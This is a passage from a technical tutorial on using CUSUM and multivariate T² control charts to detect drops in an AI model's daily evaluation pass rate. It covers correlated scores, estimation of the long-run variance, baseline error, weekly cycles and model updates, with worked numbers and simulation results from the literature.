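The earlier rule, which sets the allowance at half the shift, gave the company an allowance of 0.53σ, but Kim and colleagues recommend k = 0.1 for this chart. Liu gives a range of 0.01 to 0.1, with smaller values for strongly correlated or highly non-normal scores.

The central limit theorem applies only when many scores are combined. If the allowance k is large and the limit H is low, a few extreme scores can cause a false alarm, so the shape of the distribution still matters. A false alarm requires a long accumulation of mildly bad scores when k is small and H is high. Under the Brownian approximation, with independent scores and an ARL0 of 550, the final climb from zero to H takes about a week when k = 0.53 and about eight weeks when k = 0.1.

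For the exponential scores from the start of this section, a smaller k brings the actual ARL0 much closer to the intended 550. At k = 0.53, the limit intended to give 550 actually gave about 125, which is too low by more than three quarters. At k = 0.1, the corresponding limit gives about 445, which is too low by about a fifth. However, the smaller k also makes the CUSUM slower to respond to shifts as large as the company's three-point drop.

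### The company's threshold

With k = 0.1, the company's allowance is 0.1 × 2.8, or about 0.28 points. Suppose first that its daily scores are independent, so Ω² = σ². Then Ω²/2K² = 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50, and an ARL0 of 550 requires exp(x) − 1 − x = 11. This gives x ≈ 2.69 and H + 1.166σ ≈ 13.4σ, so the control limit H is about 12.3σ, or 35 percentage points. Without the overshoot correction of 1.166σ, the formula would give an ARL0 of 409 days for the same limit.

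Now suppose that the scores follow a first-order autoregression, in which each day's deviation from the baseline is a fixed fraction of the previous day's plus fresh noise. If the fraction is 0.5, the correlation between scores is 0.5 at one day's distance, 0.25 at two days, 0.125 at three, and so on. These correlations add up to 1, so Ω² = σ² × (1 + 2 × 1) = 3σ². The same calculation then goes as follows:

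| | Independent scores | Lag-one correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ω² | σ² | 3σ² |
| Ω²/2K² | 50 | 150 |
| Required exp(x) − 1 − x | 11 | 3.67 |
| x | 2.69 | 1.88 |
| H + 1.166Ω | 13.4σ | 28.2σ |
| H | 12.3σ | 26.2σ |
| H in percentage points | 35 | 74 |

The 74-point limit, H, applies to the shortfall accumulated over many days, not to a single score, which can only range from 0 to 100. If the pass rate stayed three points below the baseline, the sum would rise by about 2.7 points a day.

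Ignoring the correlation would cause many more false alarms. If the company kept the limit of 12.3σ when the lag-one correlation was really 0.5, x would be only 0.95 and the formula would give an ARL0 of about 96 days, or one false alarm about every three months instead of every eighteen. Allowing for correlation when the scores were actually independent would make the chart very slow to detect a real change. With a limit of 26.2σ, the ARL0 would then be about 11,500 days, or more than thirty years.

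All this assumes the company knows Ω², which is much harder to estimate than an average. *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart* (Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2009) gives an automated way to estimate it from a stretch of training data.

### How well the formula held up in simulation

Kim and colleagues tested their chart on artificial scores whose σ² and Ω² they knew exactly, which separates errors in the formula from errors in estimating its inputs. They used two-sided charts with k = 0.1 and a target ARL0 of 10,000. In their method, if the lag-one correlation exceeds 0.5, the chart uses averages of consecutive scores, in batches just large enough to bring the correlation down to 0.5. When the correlation between single scores was 0.9, for example, each batch held seven scores.

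Chen and Cheng, in *Designing X Charts for Known Autocorrelations and Unknown Marginal Distribution*, reprint most of the 2007 results for normal scores. Lee reports the chart's results at a correlation of 0.7 and for exponentially distributed scores, from 4,000 simulated runs in each case. These are the average numbers of scores before a false alarm:

| Lag-one correlation | Normal scores | Exponential scores |
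|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,585 | – |
| 0.25 | 10,846 | 10,557 |
| 0.5 | 11,356 | 11,497 |
| 0.7 | 11,376 | 11,392 |
| 0.9 | 11,668 | 12,153 |
| 0.95 | 12,032 | – |
| 0.99 | 12,735 | – |

Almost all of these are 6% to 27% above the target, so false alarms would be somewhat rarer than promised and detection somewhat slower than necessary. The two columns are also close to each other, as one would hope with a distribution-free chart.

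The alternatives did much worse on the same kinds of data. Lee applied a classical CUSUM, with an allowance of k = 0.5 and a limit designed for independent normal scores, to normal scores with a correlation of 0.7. Its ARL0 was 74 instead of 10,000. The 2007 formula gives about 22 for that allowance and limit, so it would not have predicted the ARL0 well either. This is a good reason to follow the formula's restriction to small allowances and its batching rule.

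Lee also tried a chart that averages scores in batches and treats the averages as normally distributed. Its ARL0 was close to the target for normal scores, but was 823 for exponential scores with a correlation of only 0.25. A CUSUM built for one time-series model had an ARL0 of 6,450 on exponential scores that followed a different model with a correlation of 0.8. The 2007 chart had an ARL0 of 11,622 on the same process.

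The hardest test used customers' waiting times in a single-server queue. Many of these waits are exactly zero, the rest have a long right tail, and a long wait for one customer usually means a long wait for the next. The time that requests to an AI model wait for a free server could behave similarly. When the server was busy 30% of the time, the ARL0 was 9,236, so false alarms came about 8% more often than intended. When it was busy 60% of the time, the ARL0 was 13,504, or 35% above the target.

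The approximation is more accurate at a target of 10,000, because a higher limit takes longer to reach. Chen and Cheng also ran the chart with a target of 1,000, much closer to the company's 550, on scores with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. They obtained 999 for independent scores, 1,196 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1,292 at 0.9. The error of about 20% at a correlation of 0.5 suggests that the company's limit of 26.2σ would give rather more than 550 days between false alarms. By the same reasoning, keeping the limit of 12.3σ would probably give somewhat more than 96 days, still far fewer than the company wanted.

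These simulations also make the formula look more accurate than it is for skewed scores, because they all used two-sided charts, in which errors in opposite directions can offset each other. For example, with independent exponential scores, k = 0.1 and a two-sided target of 10,000 scores between false alarms, each sum alone should average 20,000. An exact calculation gives about 11,500 for the sum that detects rises and about 43,800 for the sum that detects falls. Together they produce a false alarm about every 9,100 scores, which is close to the target despite the large error in each sum.

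The company's chart detects changes in only one direction, so there is no such compensation. This hardly matters for its pass rate, which is nearly symmetric, but if the company applied the same chart to rises in answer length, it should expect more false alarms than the formula gives. It could get a better estimate of how many from a simulation that draws the reference scores in blocks of consecutive days to preserve their order.

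### When the limit theorem fails

The derivation requires Ω² to be finite and greater than zero. Liu cites a textbook's advice that relying on the functional central limit theorem is usually reasonable in practice whenever Ω² is finite. However, Ω² is not finite for some realistic streams.

One cause is long memory, in which correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. For example, if the correlation at a lag of ℓ days is proportional to ℓ^−0.4, the standard deviation of the running total grows like n^0.8 instead of √n. The noise builds up much faster than in a Brownian motion, so no value of Ω² makes the formula right. A pass rate measured on live traffic might behave like this if the mix of users varies on every timescale from days to years. An unknown baseline has an even stronger effect, because the correlation it creates never fades.

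Very heavy tails are another cause. If the chance of a value above y falls more slowly than 1/y², the scores have infinite variance, and a single enormous value can outweigh the rest of the sum. The running total then approaches a process with sudden jumps, which can cross H in one step. Pass rates and refusal rates don't have this problem because they lie between 0% and 100%, but the cost or duration of long agent sessions might. Capping each value at a high level or switching to ranks makes the variance finite, but a chart of capped values will respond less to a change that affects only the extreme sessions.

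At the other extreme, Ω² is zero if the company charts the daily change in its pass rate. Each rise cancels an earlier fall, so the total never builds up. A lasting drop in the pass rate produces only one bad value, on the day it happens.

The theorem also assumes that the stream has a stable pattern while nothing is wrong. If the average pass rate on live traffic always drops at weekends, the company should subtract that predictable dip before it starts the CUSUM.

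The formula gives a control limit even when these failures occur, because any estimate of Ω² from a limited reference period is finite, whether or not the true value exists. One check is to repeat the estimate on longer and longer stretches of the reference period. If the estimate keeps growing instead of levelling off, the company has reason to suspect long memory or a drifting baseline, and should not trust the limit.

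## How much reference data is needed, and when must the baseline be reset?

The control limit of 12.3σ gives the company an ARL0 of 550 days if its unchanged model's true average pass rate is 80%. But the company estimated that pass rate, σ and Ω² from its reference period, and another reference period would have produced slightly different estimates. The ARL0 of the chart it is running can be very different from the ARL0 averaged over all the reference periods it might have had.

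### A small error in the baseline

Suppose the reference period contains 100 independent daily scores. Their average has a standard error of σ/√100 = 0.1σ, or 0.28 percentage points. That sounds negligible, but with k = 0.1 the allowance K is also 0.1σ. If the company's estimate of the baseline is 0.1σ too high, every normal day looks 0.1σ worse than it was, which exactly cancels the allowance. The sum then has no tendency to drift back towards zero, and it wanders until it reaches H. Without drift, the threshold formula reduces to

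ARL0 ≈ (H + 1.166Ω)²/Ω²,

which gives about 180 days. An estimate that is 0.1σ too low doubles the effective allowance and raises ARL0 to about 2,600 days, or seven years. The same calculation for other allowances, each with H set for 550 days, gives:

| Estimated baseline | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ too high | 180 | 180 | 270 |
| Correct | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| 0.1σ too low | 4,700 | 2,600 | 1,200 |

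About one company in six would overestimate its baseline by at least 0.1σ. A small allowance k makes the chart less sensitive to unusual distributions and correlation but more sensitive to errors in the baseline. For a nearly normal score such as the pass rate, this added sensitivity is a reason to choose a larger k.

With k = 0.01, the standard error would shrink to the size of the allowance only after 10,000 scores, or 27 years of daily runs. After 100 scores, there is a 46% chance that the estimate is too high by more than the allowance, which makes the sum climb steadily even though nothing has changed. Raising H normally makes false alarms exponentially rarer, but it delays those caused by a steady climb only in proportion to the increase in H. At a target as short as 550 days, however, the loss of ARL0 is no worse than with k = 0.1, because a chart with such a small allowance produces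 most of its false alarms through random fluctuation anyway.

Adding reference data reduces the uncertainty in ARL0 only slowly. With k = 0.1 and 1,000 independent scores, ARL0 ranges from about 370 to 860 days if the baseline is off by up to one standard error in either direction. With 10,000 scores, the range is 480 to 630 days. Correlation between scores increases the baseline error, because the standard error of the average is then Ω/√n. At a lag-one correlation of 0.5, the company needs 300 days of scores to estimate the average as precisely as it could from 100 independent days. Sending more prompts a day reduces both σ and the error in the baseline, so it doesn't help if the company shrinks K in the same proportion.

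Errors in σ matter less. An estimate of σ from 100 normally distributed scores is typically off by about 7%, which puts ARL0 between about 410 and 760 days.

### Guarding against an unlucky reference period

With k = 0.1, H = 12.3σ and 100 reference scores, the ARL0 averaged over all possible reference periods is about 2,700 days, again because a few very long waits pull it up. Lowering H to about 9.3σ would bring this average down to 550 days, but half of the companies that did so would have an ARL0 below about 250 days.

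Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) point out in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* that correcting the average in this way moves the threshold in the wrong direction. Their example is a CUSUM with an allowance of half a standard deviation and an intended ARL0 of 100. Even with 1,000 reference scores, its actual ARL0 varied substantially between reference samples.

They propose a threshold that meets the target for most reference samples, for example 90% of them. The company first calculates the usual threshold from its reference data. It then draws many artificial reference samples from those data and estimates the baseline again from each. The original data serve as the truth in this simulation, so the company can work out how far the threshold calculated from each artificial sample falls below the one required to meet the target with that sample's baseline.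 Finally, it raises its own threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the artificial samples.

Gandy and Kvaløy report only modestly slower detection, but the delay depends on the allowance, k. To account for baseline error alone, the company with k = 0.53 and 100 reference scores would have to raise H from about 4.3σ to 5.3σ, which would delay detection of a three-point drop by about two days. With k = 0.1, it would have to raise H from 12.3σ to about 29σ, which would delay detection by about seventeen days. If the scores are correlated, the company would again have to resample in blocks of consecutive days.

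### Estimating Ω²

The simplest way to estimate the variance parameter Ω² is to divide the reference period into b consecutive batches of m scores, average each batch, and multiply the variance of those averages by m. Longer batches capture more of the correlation between days, but there are fewer of them, so the estimate is noisier. With 20 batches, the estimate's standard deviation is about 32% of Ω².

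If the company has only 100 days of data, dividing them into 20 batches gives five days per batch, which is too short when the lag-one correlation is 0.5. The batch averages would then give a long-run variance of about 2.2σ² instead of the correct 3σ², because the estimate leaves out correlation between days in different batches. A control limit based on 2.2σ² would reduce ARL0 from 550 days to about 330, even if the baseline were exactly right.

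A second estimator uses standardized time series, a technique from the analysis of computer simulations. It measures how far the running average wanders inside a batch before it settles at the batch's final average. For each batch, Lee computes

Z = m^(−3/2) × the sum over j from 1 to m of f(j/m) × j × (average of the whole batch − average of its first j scores),

with the weights f(t) = √840 (3t² − 3t + ½). The average of Z² over all overlapping batches estimates Ω². For long batches, the standard deviation of this estimate is about √(0.819/b) times Ω², where b is the length of the data divided by the batch length. That is 20% when b = 20.

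The user still has to choose a batch length. Lee's procedure starts with 256 batches of 16 scores and lengthens the batches until their Z values pass statistical tests for independence and normality. It then triples the length as a precaution. If the training data run out first, the procedure uses the longest batch length that still gives at least 20 batches. Liu suggests using this 20-batch rule from the start as a quick heuristic.

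Lee also tests a simpler estimator, which treats the batch averages as a first-order autoregression. It multiplies their variance by m(1 + φ)/(1 − φ), where φ is the correlation between neighbouring averages. The method makes the batches long enough that φ is very probably below 0.4, and it requires at least 1,024 batches.

Lee and colleagues concluded that neither estimator seriously degraded the chart. Lee's simulations used a target ARL0 of 10,000 and drew a new set of 10,000 training scores for each of 4,000 runs:

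| Score stream | σ² and Ω² known | Standardized time series | Autoregressive estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | 11,356 | 10,597 | 13,129 |
| Normal, correlation 0.9 | 11,668 | 11,567 | 9,910 |
| Exponential, correlation 0.5 | 11,497 | 10,480 | 13,135 |
| Exponential, correlation 0.9 | 12,153 | 11,897 | 10,195 |
| Queue waiting times, server 30% busy | 9,236 | 13,653 | 13,547 |
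| Queue waiting times, server 60% busy | 13,504 | 16,100 | 11,149 |

Almost all the averages are above the target, by as much as 61% for the busier queue, but they are taken over 4,000 training sets and don't show how many of those sets led to a much shorter ARL0. The simulated charts also measured deviations from the true baseline, which removes the error that mattered most in the company's example. At a correlation of 0.9, even 10,000 training scores, a hundred times as many as the company has, leave a standard error of 0.044σ in the baseline, nearly half the allowance.

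### What the reference data cannot rule out

Better estimators can't remove the difficulty entirely, because Ω² includes the effect of very slow fluctuations, which may hardly show within the reference period. Pötscher (2002), in *Lower Risk Bounds and Properties of Confidence Sets for Ill‐Posed Estimation Problems*, proved that the worst-case expected error in estimating the long-run variance, over the kinds of process econometricians commonly allow, is infinite at every sample size. Confidence sets for it are close to uninformative. A guaranteed upper bound on Ω² must therefore rely partly on an assumption about how quickly the correlations fade.

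Müller (2007), in *A theory of robust long-run variance estimation*, studied long-run variance estimators that rescale properly when the units change and converge to the right answer in an ideal model, such as independent normal noise. He showed that a slight change to the model can make any such estimator converge to any chosen wrong positive value, even though the path of the running total becomes indistinguishable from the original as the sample grows.

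In his simulations, he took a series with a true long-run variance of 1, kept its five slowest components at full strength and cut the variance of all faster ones to a quarter. A standard estimator with automatic settings mostly measured the fast components. With 120 observations, the middle 80% of its estimates ran from 0.23 to 0.50. With 960, they ran from 0.24 to 0.28, so more data narrowed the range of the estimates but did not bring them closer to 1.

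If the company underestimated Ω² by the same factor of four, using σ² when the true value was 4σ², its ARL0 would be about 70 days instead of 550. Müller proposes estimators that never become exact, however much data arrives, but are more robust. Müller (2014) also notes in *HAC Corrections for Strongly Autocorrelated Time Series* that the usual corrections for correlation do poorly in small samples when the correlation is strong. He addresses this by assuming that the slow behaviour follows a first-order autoregression.

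It would help the company to state such an assumption openly, for example that a problem on the provider's servers never affects two scores taken more than two weeks apart. It can then calculate H for several plausible values of Ω² and see how much the choice matters. Engineers who know how the service works may have better grounds for that assumption than 100 scores can provide.

### Daily and weekly cycles

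Some slow patterns are predictable. Demand for AI services peaks in working hours and falls at weekends, and a provider short of capacity might send requests to a compressed version of the model. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for this effect in a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o. From August to October 2025, they asked it the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours and collected 6,930 answers.

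The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no upward or downward trend. Tschisgale and Wulff attributed about 20% of the variance of the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms, with a swing of 0.14 from the highest point to the lowest. They found peaks at 21 and 31 hours, but none at exactly 24, and took the two peaks as signs of a daily rhythm that changes over the week. They did not test whether server load was the cause.

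The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it looks. The analysis tested nearly 90 frequencies at the 5% significance level, so about four would be significant by chance, and six were. The total variance is also close to what random sampling alone would produce. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.0068 without a cycle. A cycle of the reported size would raise that to about 0.008, but the study's figures imply 0.0069.

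*GardenBench* (2026), a small daily benchmark, reports accuracy for many models from 17 to 31 August 2026. Every model's accuracy varied slightly on the same tasks, with the two DeepSeek V4 models varying most, and no model showed a consistent trend. Two weeks is too short to distinguish a weekly cycle from ordinary noise.

The company should still plan for cycles, because ignoring a real one can shorten ARL0 and the precautions take little effort. Suppose the pass rate is two points lower at weekends and the company takes its baseline only from weekdays. The baseline is then 0.57 points too high for the whole week, which is twice the allowance, and ARL0 falls to less than three months. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data over whole weeks at evenly spaced times. Batches for estimating Ω² should also last whole weeks, so that the cycle averages out within each batch. Twenty one-week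 batches take 140 days.

If a weekly cycle is large, the company can subtract a separate average for each day of the week. Fourteen weeks provide only 14 scores for each average, but the errors in the seven averages partly cancel over a week, so the long-run error is no larger than with a single baseline. *Machine Learning Control Charts for Monitoring Spatio-Temporal Data Streams*, by Zhou, Jin and Qiu, uses a more general version. It estimates how the mean and the correlations vary over one full season, repeats that pattern into the future, and removes from each new observation what the pattern and the earlier data predict. This works only if later seasons resemble the first. A company that samples live traffic from students would need at least a year of data to learn the effect of school holidays.

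### After an announced update

When the provider announces a new version, the old baseline no longer describes the current system. If the company starts a new reference period, any loss of quality caused by the update becomes part of the new baseline. With a reset after each update, four updates that each lowered the pass rate by two points would take it from 80% to 72% without an alarm.

It is better to compare the two versions side by side first, while the old one is still available. Many providers keep dated versions, like the one Tschisgale and Wulff used, available for a time after a newer one appears. If the company sends both versions the same 200 prompts each day, the daily difference between their pass rates has a standard deviation of about four points, assuming independent answers. After two weeks, the standard error of the average difference is about 1.1 points, so a three-point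 fall would be fairly clear. Anything that affects both versions equally, such as a change in the judge, cancels out.

Once the company accepts the new version, it can begin a new reference period. It should also keep a minimum pass rate that stays the same when the baseline changes, so that it notices if individually acceptable losses add up to an unacceptable one.

Frequent updates make long reference periods impractical. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year came roughly ten weeks apart, so an update would often have interrupted a 100-day reference period. If the side-by-side scores fluctuate in much the same way, the company could temporarily keep its old estimates of σ and Ω² and estimate only the new average. It could also raise H during the first weeks, in the way Gandy and Kvaløy suggest, and lower it as the data accumulate.

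If engineers investigate an alarm and find no change, the company can keep the baseline and just set the sum back to zero.

### Charts that update their own baseline

A self-starting chart doesn't need a long reference period. It compares each new score with the average and standard deviation of all earlier scores, then includes the new score in later comparisons. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (Lombard and Hawkins, 2019) describes the version for independent, normally distributed scores. The company would subtract the previous average from the new score, divide by the previous standard deviation, and multiply by √((n − 1)/n), where n is the number of scores so far, including the new one. As long as the score distribution hasn't changed, the result follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The chart then converts the result to the standard normal value at the same percentile.

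The converted values are exactly normal and independent, even though their histories overlap. The company can therefore use the control limits for a known baseline after a warm-up of as few as three scores. By comparison, Lombard and Hawkins say that a chart with a fixed, estimated baseline needs many hundreds of reference readings before its run lengths come close to those for a known baseline.

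Statisticians disagree about how much a self-starting chart achieves. In 2015, Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer objected that two users of the same chart will have different average run lengths if their first readings differ. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the method requires a fresh warm-up after every alarm, so no user keeps one set of early readings, and the average over many restarts equals the target. This helps someone who runs hundreds of charts, but the company expects a false alarm only every eighteen months and may never restart often enough for its own average to get close to the target. A stronger argument for the chart is that, judged before the warm-up begins, the chance of a false alarm within any given period, such as the first 30 days, is exactly what it would be with a known baseline. By contrast, a chart with a fixed baseline can still produce many early alarms even after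 it is corrected to give the right average run length.

Charts based on ranks extend the idea to scores that aren't normally distributed. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) ranks each score among those seen so far. It needs no estimate of σ, so estimation error doesn't make its false-alarm rate vary between users. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* updates its percentile estimates with every score and uses the same control limits as if the percentiles were known. These guarantees still require independent scores, so a self-starting chart does not solve the problem of estimating Ω².

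Updating the baseline can also make a fault look normal. Suppose the pass rate falls from 80% to 77% after only five good days. Twenty days later, 20 of the 25 scores in the baseline average come from the degraded model and have pulled it down by 2.4 points. With an allowance of 0.28 points, the sum would on average peak at about 23 points, well below the limit of 35, and then decline. After 100 good days, 20 bad days would lower the baseline by only half a point, and the chart would detect the drop easily.

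Slow drift is harder to detect, especially for a baseline that forgets old data. Suppose the pass rate declines steadily by two points a year after 100 stable days. Ignoring noise, a chart with K = 0.28 and H = 35 points would behave as follows:

| Baseline | Time from the start of the decline to an alarm |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the average of the 100 stable days | About 5½ months |
| Average of all scores so far | About 7 months |
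| Average of the latest 100 days | No alarm |

The rolling average lags about 50 days behind the current pass rate, and in that time the model loses about 0.28 points, which the allowance absorbs. After eighteen months the pass rate would be down by three points, as much as in the sudden drop the company set out to catch. The company can detect this decline by keeping the original baseline and comparing each updated one with it. If the scores are independent, the difference between two 100-day averages has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a three-point loss would be easy to see.

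## How can many correlated scores be watched at once?

So far the company has monitored one number a day. It could also track refusal rates, answer lengths, response times and a separate pass rate for each kind of task. Scores recorded on the same day are usually correlated. For example, a faulty server may lower the scores on several tasks at once, and a judge that becomes stricter lowers all the scores it gives. Statisticians call this spatial dependence, a term they also use for correlation between measurements taken at neighbouring places.

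Even slight spatial dependence makes the daily pass rate much more variable. If every pair of the company's 200 answers had a correlation of only 0.02, the variance of the daily pass rate would be about five times (1 + 199 × 0.02) as large as if the answers were independent. Its standard deviation would be 6.3 percentage points instead of 2.8. A chart of the overall pass rate accounts for this as long as the company estimates σ and Ω² from the daily rates themselves. With several charts, the correlations between them also matter.

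Suppose the company divides its prompts into 20 tasks of ten prompts each and gives every task its own chart with an ARL0 of 550 days. If the tasks are independent, there will be a false alarm about every four weeks. If the 20 scores always move together, all the charts will raise false alarms on the same day, once every 550 days on average. Real scores fall between these two cases, so the company can't tell how often it will investigate a false alarm unless it knows the correlations.

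Raising the ARL0 of each chart to 11,000 days would restore the overall ARL0 to 550 days if the tasks are independent, and would be conservative if they tend to move together. With k = 0.53, this delays detection of a shift of 1.06 standard deviations by about five days. For a task with ten prompts, however, a shift of that size is about 13 points.

Separate charts also leave out the correlations between scores. If coding and mathematics scores normally rise and fall together, a day when one rises and the other falls is unusual even if neither score is extreme.

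### Turning a day's scores into one number

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free multivariate time-series monitoring with analytically determined control limits*, developed a chart that uses these correlations. The doctoral thesis by Liu gives the derivation and the detailed results. Write x for the list of p scores on a given day, μ for their baseline averages, and Σ for their covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each score on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The chart reduces the day to

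T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For a single score, T² is the square of its deviation from the baseline, with the deviation measured in standard deviations. For several uncorrelated scores, it is the sum of those squares. When scores are positively correlated, the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to movements they share and more to differences between them.

While nothing changes, T² averages exactly p. The reason is that its expected value equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ⁻¹ times the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ. That average is Σ itself, and Σ⁻¹Σ is a matrix with p ones on its diagonal. If the means then shift by δ, the average becomes Σ + δδᵀ, and the expected T² rises to

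p + δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The added term is positive for every shift, whatever its direction, so one CUSUM that looks for rises is enough:

S = max(0, previous S + T² − p − K).

Here K = kσ_T, where σ_T is the standard deviation of T². The control limit H comes from the same Brownian approximation as for a single score, using the variance parameter Ω² of the T² values.

As an example, let the company divide its prompts into 100 on coding and 100 on writing. Each pass rate has a standard deviation of four points, and suppose their correlation is ρ = 0.6. With the shifts δ₁ and δ₂ measured in standard deviations, the added term is (δ₁² − 2ρδ₁δ₂ + δ₂²)/(1 − ρ²). T² averages 2 before any change, and then rises as follows:

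| Change in the two pass rates | Rise in the average T² |
|---|---|
| Both fall by four points | 1.25 |
| One falls by four points | 1.56 |
| One falls by four points and the other rises by four | 5.00 |

A fall in both scores has the smallest effect because the two also tend to drop together on ordinary bad days. But a general decline in quality is probably the change the company most wants to detect.

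### How the T² chart performed

Liu simulated five correlated series, each of which also depended on its own previous value, with a lag-one correlation between 0.3 and 0.7. The target ARL0 was 550 and k was 0.05. Two of the competing charts fitted a time-series model, a vector autoregression, and monitored the errors in its predictions. One of these was a CUSUM and the other a Shewhart chart, which judges each observation on its own. These are the ranges of the average run length over six combinations of correlations, with 1,000 simulated runs for each:

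| Chart | Normal scores | Exponential scores |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based Shewhart | 524–573 | 23–35 |
| Model-based CUSUM | 530–590 | 77–120 |
| Distribution-free T² CUSUM | 533–637 | 533–643 |

The model-based charts met the target when the scores were normal, as their model assumes. With exponential scores and one observation a day, the Shewhart chart gave a false alarm about once a month instead of once every eighteen months. The distribution-free chart stayed close to its target or somewhat above it. A fourth chart also made no assumption about the distribution, but Liu had to find its limit by trial and error. Its run lengths varied so much that even an average over 1,000 runs had a standard error of about 100.

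In half of the cases, Liu gives a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring series and zero between all other pairs. No five series can have that combination of correlations, so the simulation must have used a different matrix.

A more serious limitation is that Liu estimated the chart's baseline parameters almost perfectly, by averaging estimates from 1,000 training runs of 10,000 observations each. The company has only one reference period. If it estimates μ and Σ for five independent, normal scores from 100 days, T² will average 4.95 over those days, because the estimates were fitted to them. On new days, T² will average about 5.38 even if the system hasn't changed. The difference is larger than an allowance of k = 0.1, so the sum will tend to climb, and a limit intended to give an average of 550 days between false alarms will give roughly 100. The company can remove most of this bias by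 estimating μ and Σ from one part of the reference period and the average of T² from another, although each estimate will then be noisier. With 100 scores and 100 days, it can't compute T² at all, because the estimated Σ has no inverse.

To measure detection delay, Liu let each series run normally for 2,000 observations and then shifted its mean. The next table gives the average delay when only one series shifted, with a lag-one correlation of 0.3 and weak correlation between series. The size of the shift is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, so sizes 1 and 4 correspond to about one and two standard deviations. Liu left out the model-based charts for exponential scores because they often gave false alarms.

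| Chart | Normal, size 1 | Normal, size 4 | Exponential, size 1 | Exponential, size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based Shewhart | 232 | 63 | – | – |
| Model-based CUSUM | 101 | 18 | – | – |
| Trial-and-error CUSUM | 266 | 159 | 156 | 136 |
| Distribution-free T² CUSUM | 59 | 12 | 120 | 27 |

Stronger correlation over time slowed the T² chart. At a lag-one correlation of 0.7, its delays for normal scores were 92 and 24 observations. The trial-and-error chart was faster in a few cases with small shifts and strongly correlated exponential series. It was also much faster when the shift was present from the first observation, because its statistic fluctuates widely at the start before settling.

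Liu did not compare T² with separate charts for each series, but the formula for a single score gives an estimate of how separate charts would perform. Five two-sided CUSUMs with k = 0.1 and the same overall ARL0, starting fresh, would detect the smaller shift in normal scores after about 42 observations and the larger one after about 20. The T² chart took 63 and 16. T² squares each deviation, which makes large shifts stand out more and small ones less.

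The chart also did well on measurements from a factory that etches silicon wafers. Liu set it up with 182 observations of the etching depth at five points. The correlations between points ranged from 0.75 to 0.9. On a second production line, the management team later concluded from equipment records that the process had gone wrong at observation 208. The chart gave an alarm at observation 214 and no further alarms after the equipment was adjusted. The other three charts all gave false alarms before observation 208. This is encouraging, but one fault on one line gives little evidence about the average time between false alarms.

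### What T² conceals

An alarm from T² does not show which score moved or in which direction. A rise in the pass rate from 80% to 83% raises T² as much as a fall to 77%, so the company has to look at the individual scores to tell whether the model got better or worse.

The chart also becomes less sensitive as the company adds scores that don't change. For p independent, normal scores, the standard deviation of T² is √(2p). If one of five scores shifts by 1.06 standard deviations, the average T² rises by 1.12, or 0.36 of its own standard deviation. If one of 100 scores shifts by the same amount, the rise is only 0.08 of a standard deviation, which is less than an allowance of k = 0.1. The sum then tends to drift back towards zero, and the chart may run for months without detecting the change. Averaging over all prompts similarly dilutes a failure in a small group of them.

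Changes in the variances and correlations affect T² even when no mean moves. If the covariance matrix changes from Σ to Σ̃, the expected T² becomes the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ̃, plus the term for any shift in the means. For five uncorrelated scores, a 20% increase in every variance raises the average T² from 5 to 6, as much as a shift of size 1 would. A 20% decrease would cancel the effect of such a shift. A change in the number of conversations scored each day can change the variances. If the company scores half as many on a public holiday, the variance of each daily average doubles and T² averages 10 instead of 5. Sampling the same number every day avoids this problem.

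Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply the T² chart to images in *Distribution-free image monitoring with application to battery coating process*. They explicitly assume that neither Σ nor Ω² changes when the means shift. This may be reasonable for a misaligned nozzle in a factory, but a new version of a language model could easily change the means, variability and correlations at once.

Near-duplicate scores cause a different problem because T² is very sensitive to small differences between them. If two scores have a correlation of 0.99 and move a tenth of a standard deviation each in opposite directions, the average T² rises by 2, which is more than if an uncorrelated score moved by a full standard deviation. The company should merge such scores or drop one of them.

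### Large tables with a few patterns

Suppose the 200 prompts consist of 20 tasks, each worded in ten ways. Each day's results then form a table with ten rows and 20 columns. Applying T² directly would require estimating 20,100 variances and covariances, and a few months of data is far too little for that.

Gong and colleagues' low-rank procedure for images first reduces such a table to a few numbers. The rank of a table is the smallest number of basic patterns that add up to it. In a basic pattern, each row and each column has its own factor, and each cell is the product of its row and column factors. If every prompt has the same pass rate, the table has rank one. If the pass rate is a task effect plus a wording effect, the rank is at most two.

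The procedure takes the baseline table M₀ and uses a singular value decomposition to split it into r patterns:

M₀ = λ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + λᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each u is a list of row weights, each v is a list of column weights, and λ is the strength of the pattern, called its singular value. For each new table X, the procedure then calculates two sets of numbers:

- the projections uᵢᵀXvᵢ, which measure how strongly each baseline pattern appears in the new table;
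- the r largest singular values of the residual X − M₀, which measure the strongest patterns in whatever differs from the baseline.

It combines these 2r numbers into a T² and runs a CUSUM on the result.

The projections and the residual singular values detect different changes. If a shift A is added to the baseline, the projections move by uᵢᵀAvᵢ. They detect the shift well when it resembles a baseline pattern, but may not move at all when it does not. The residual singular values respond to patterns of any shape, but noise also produces large singular values and can hide a weak shift.

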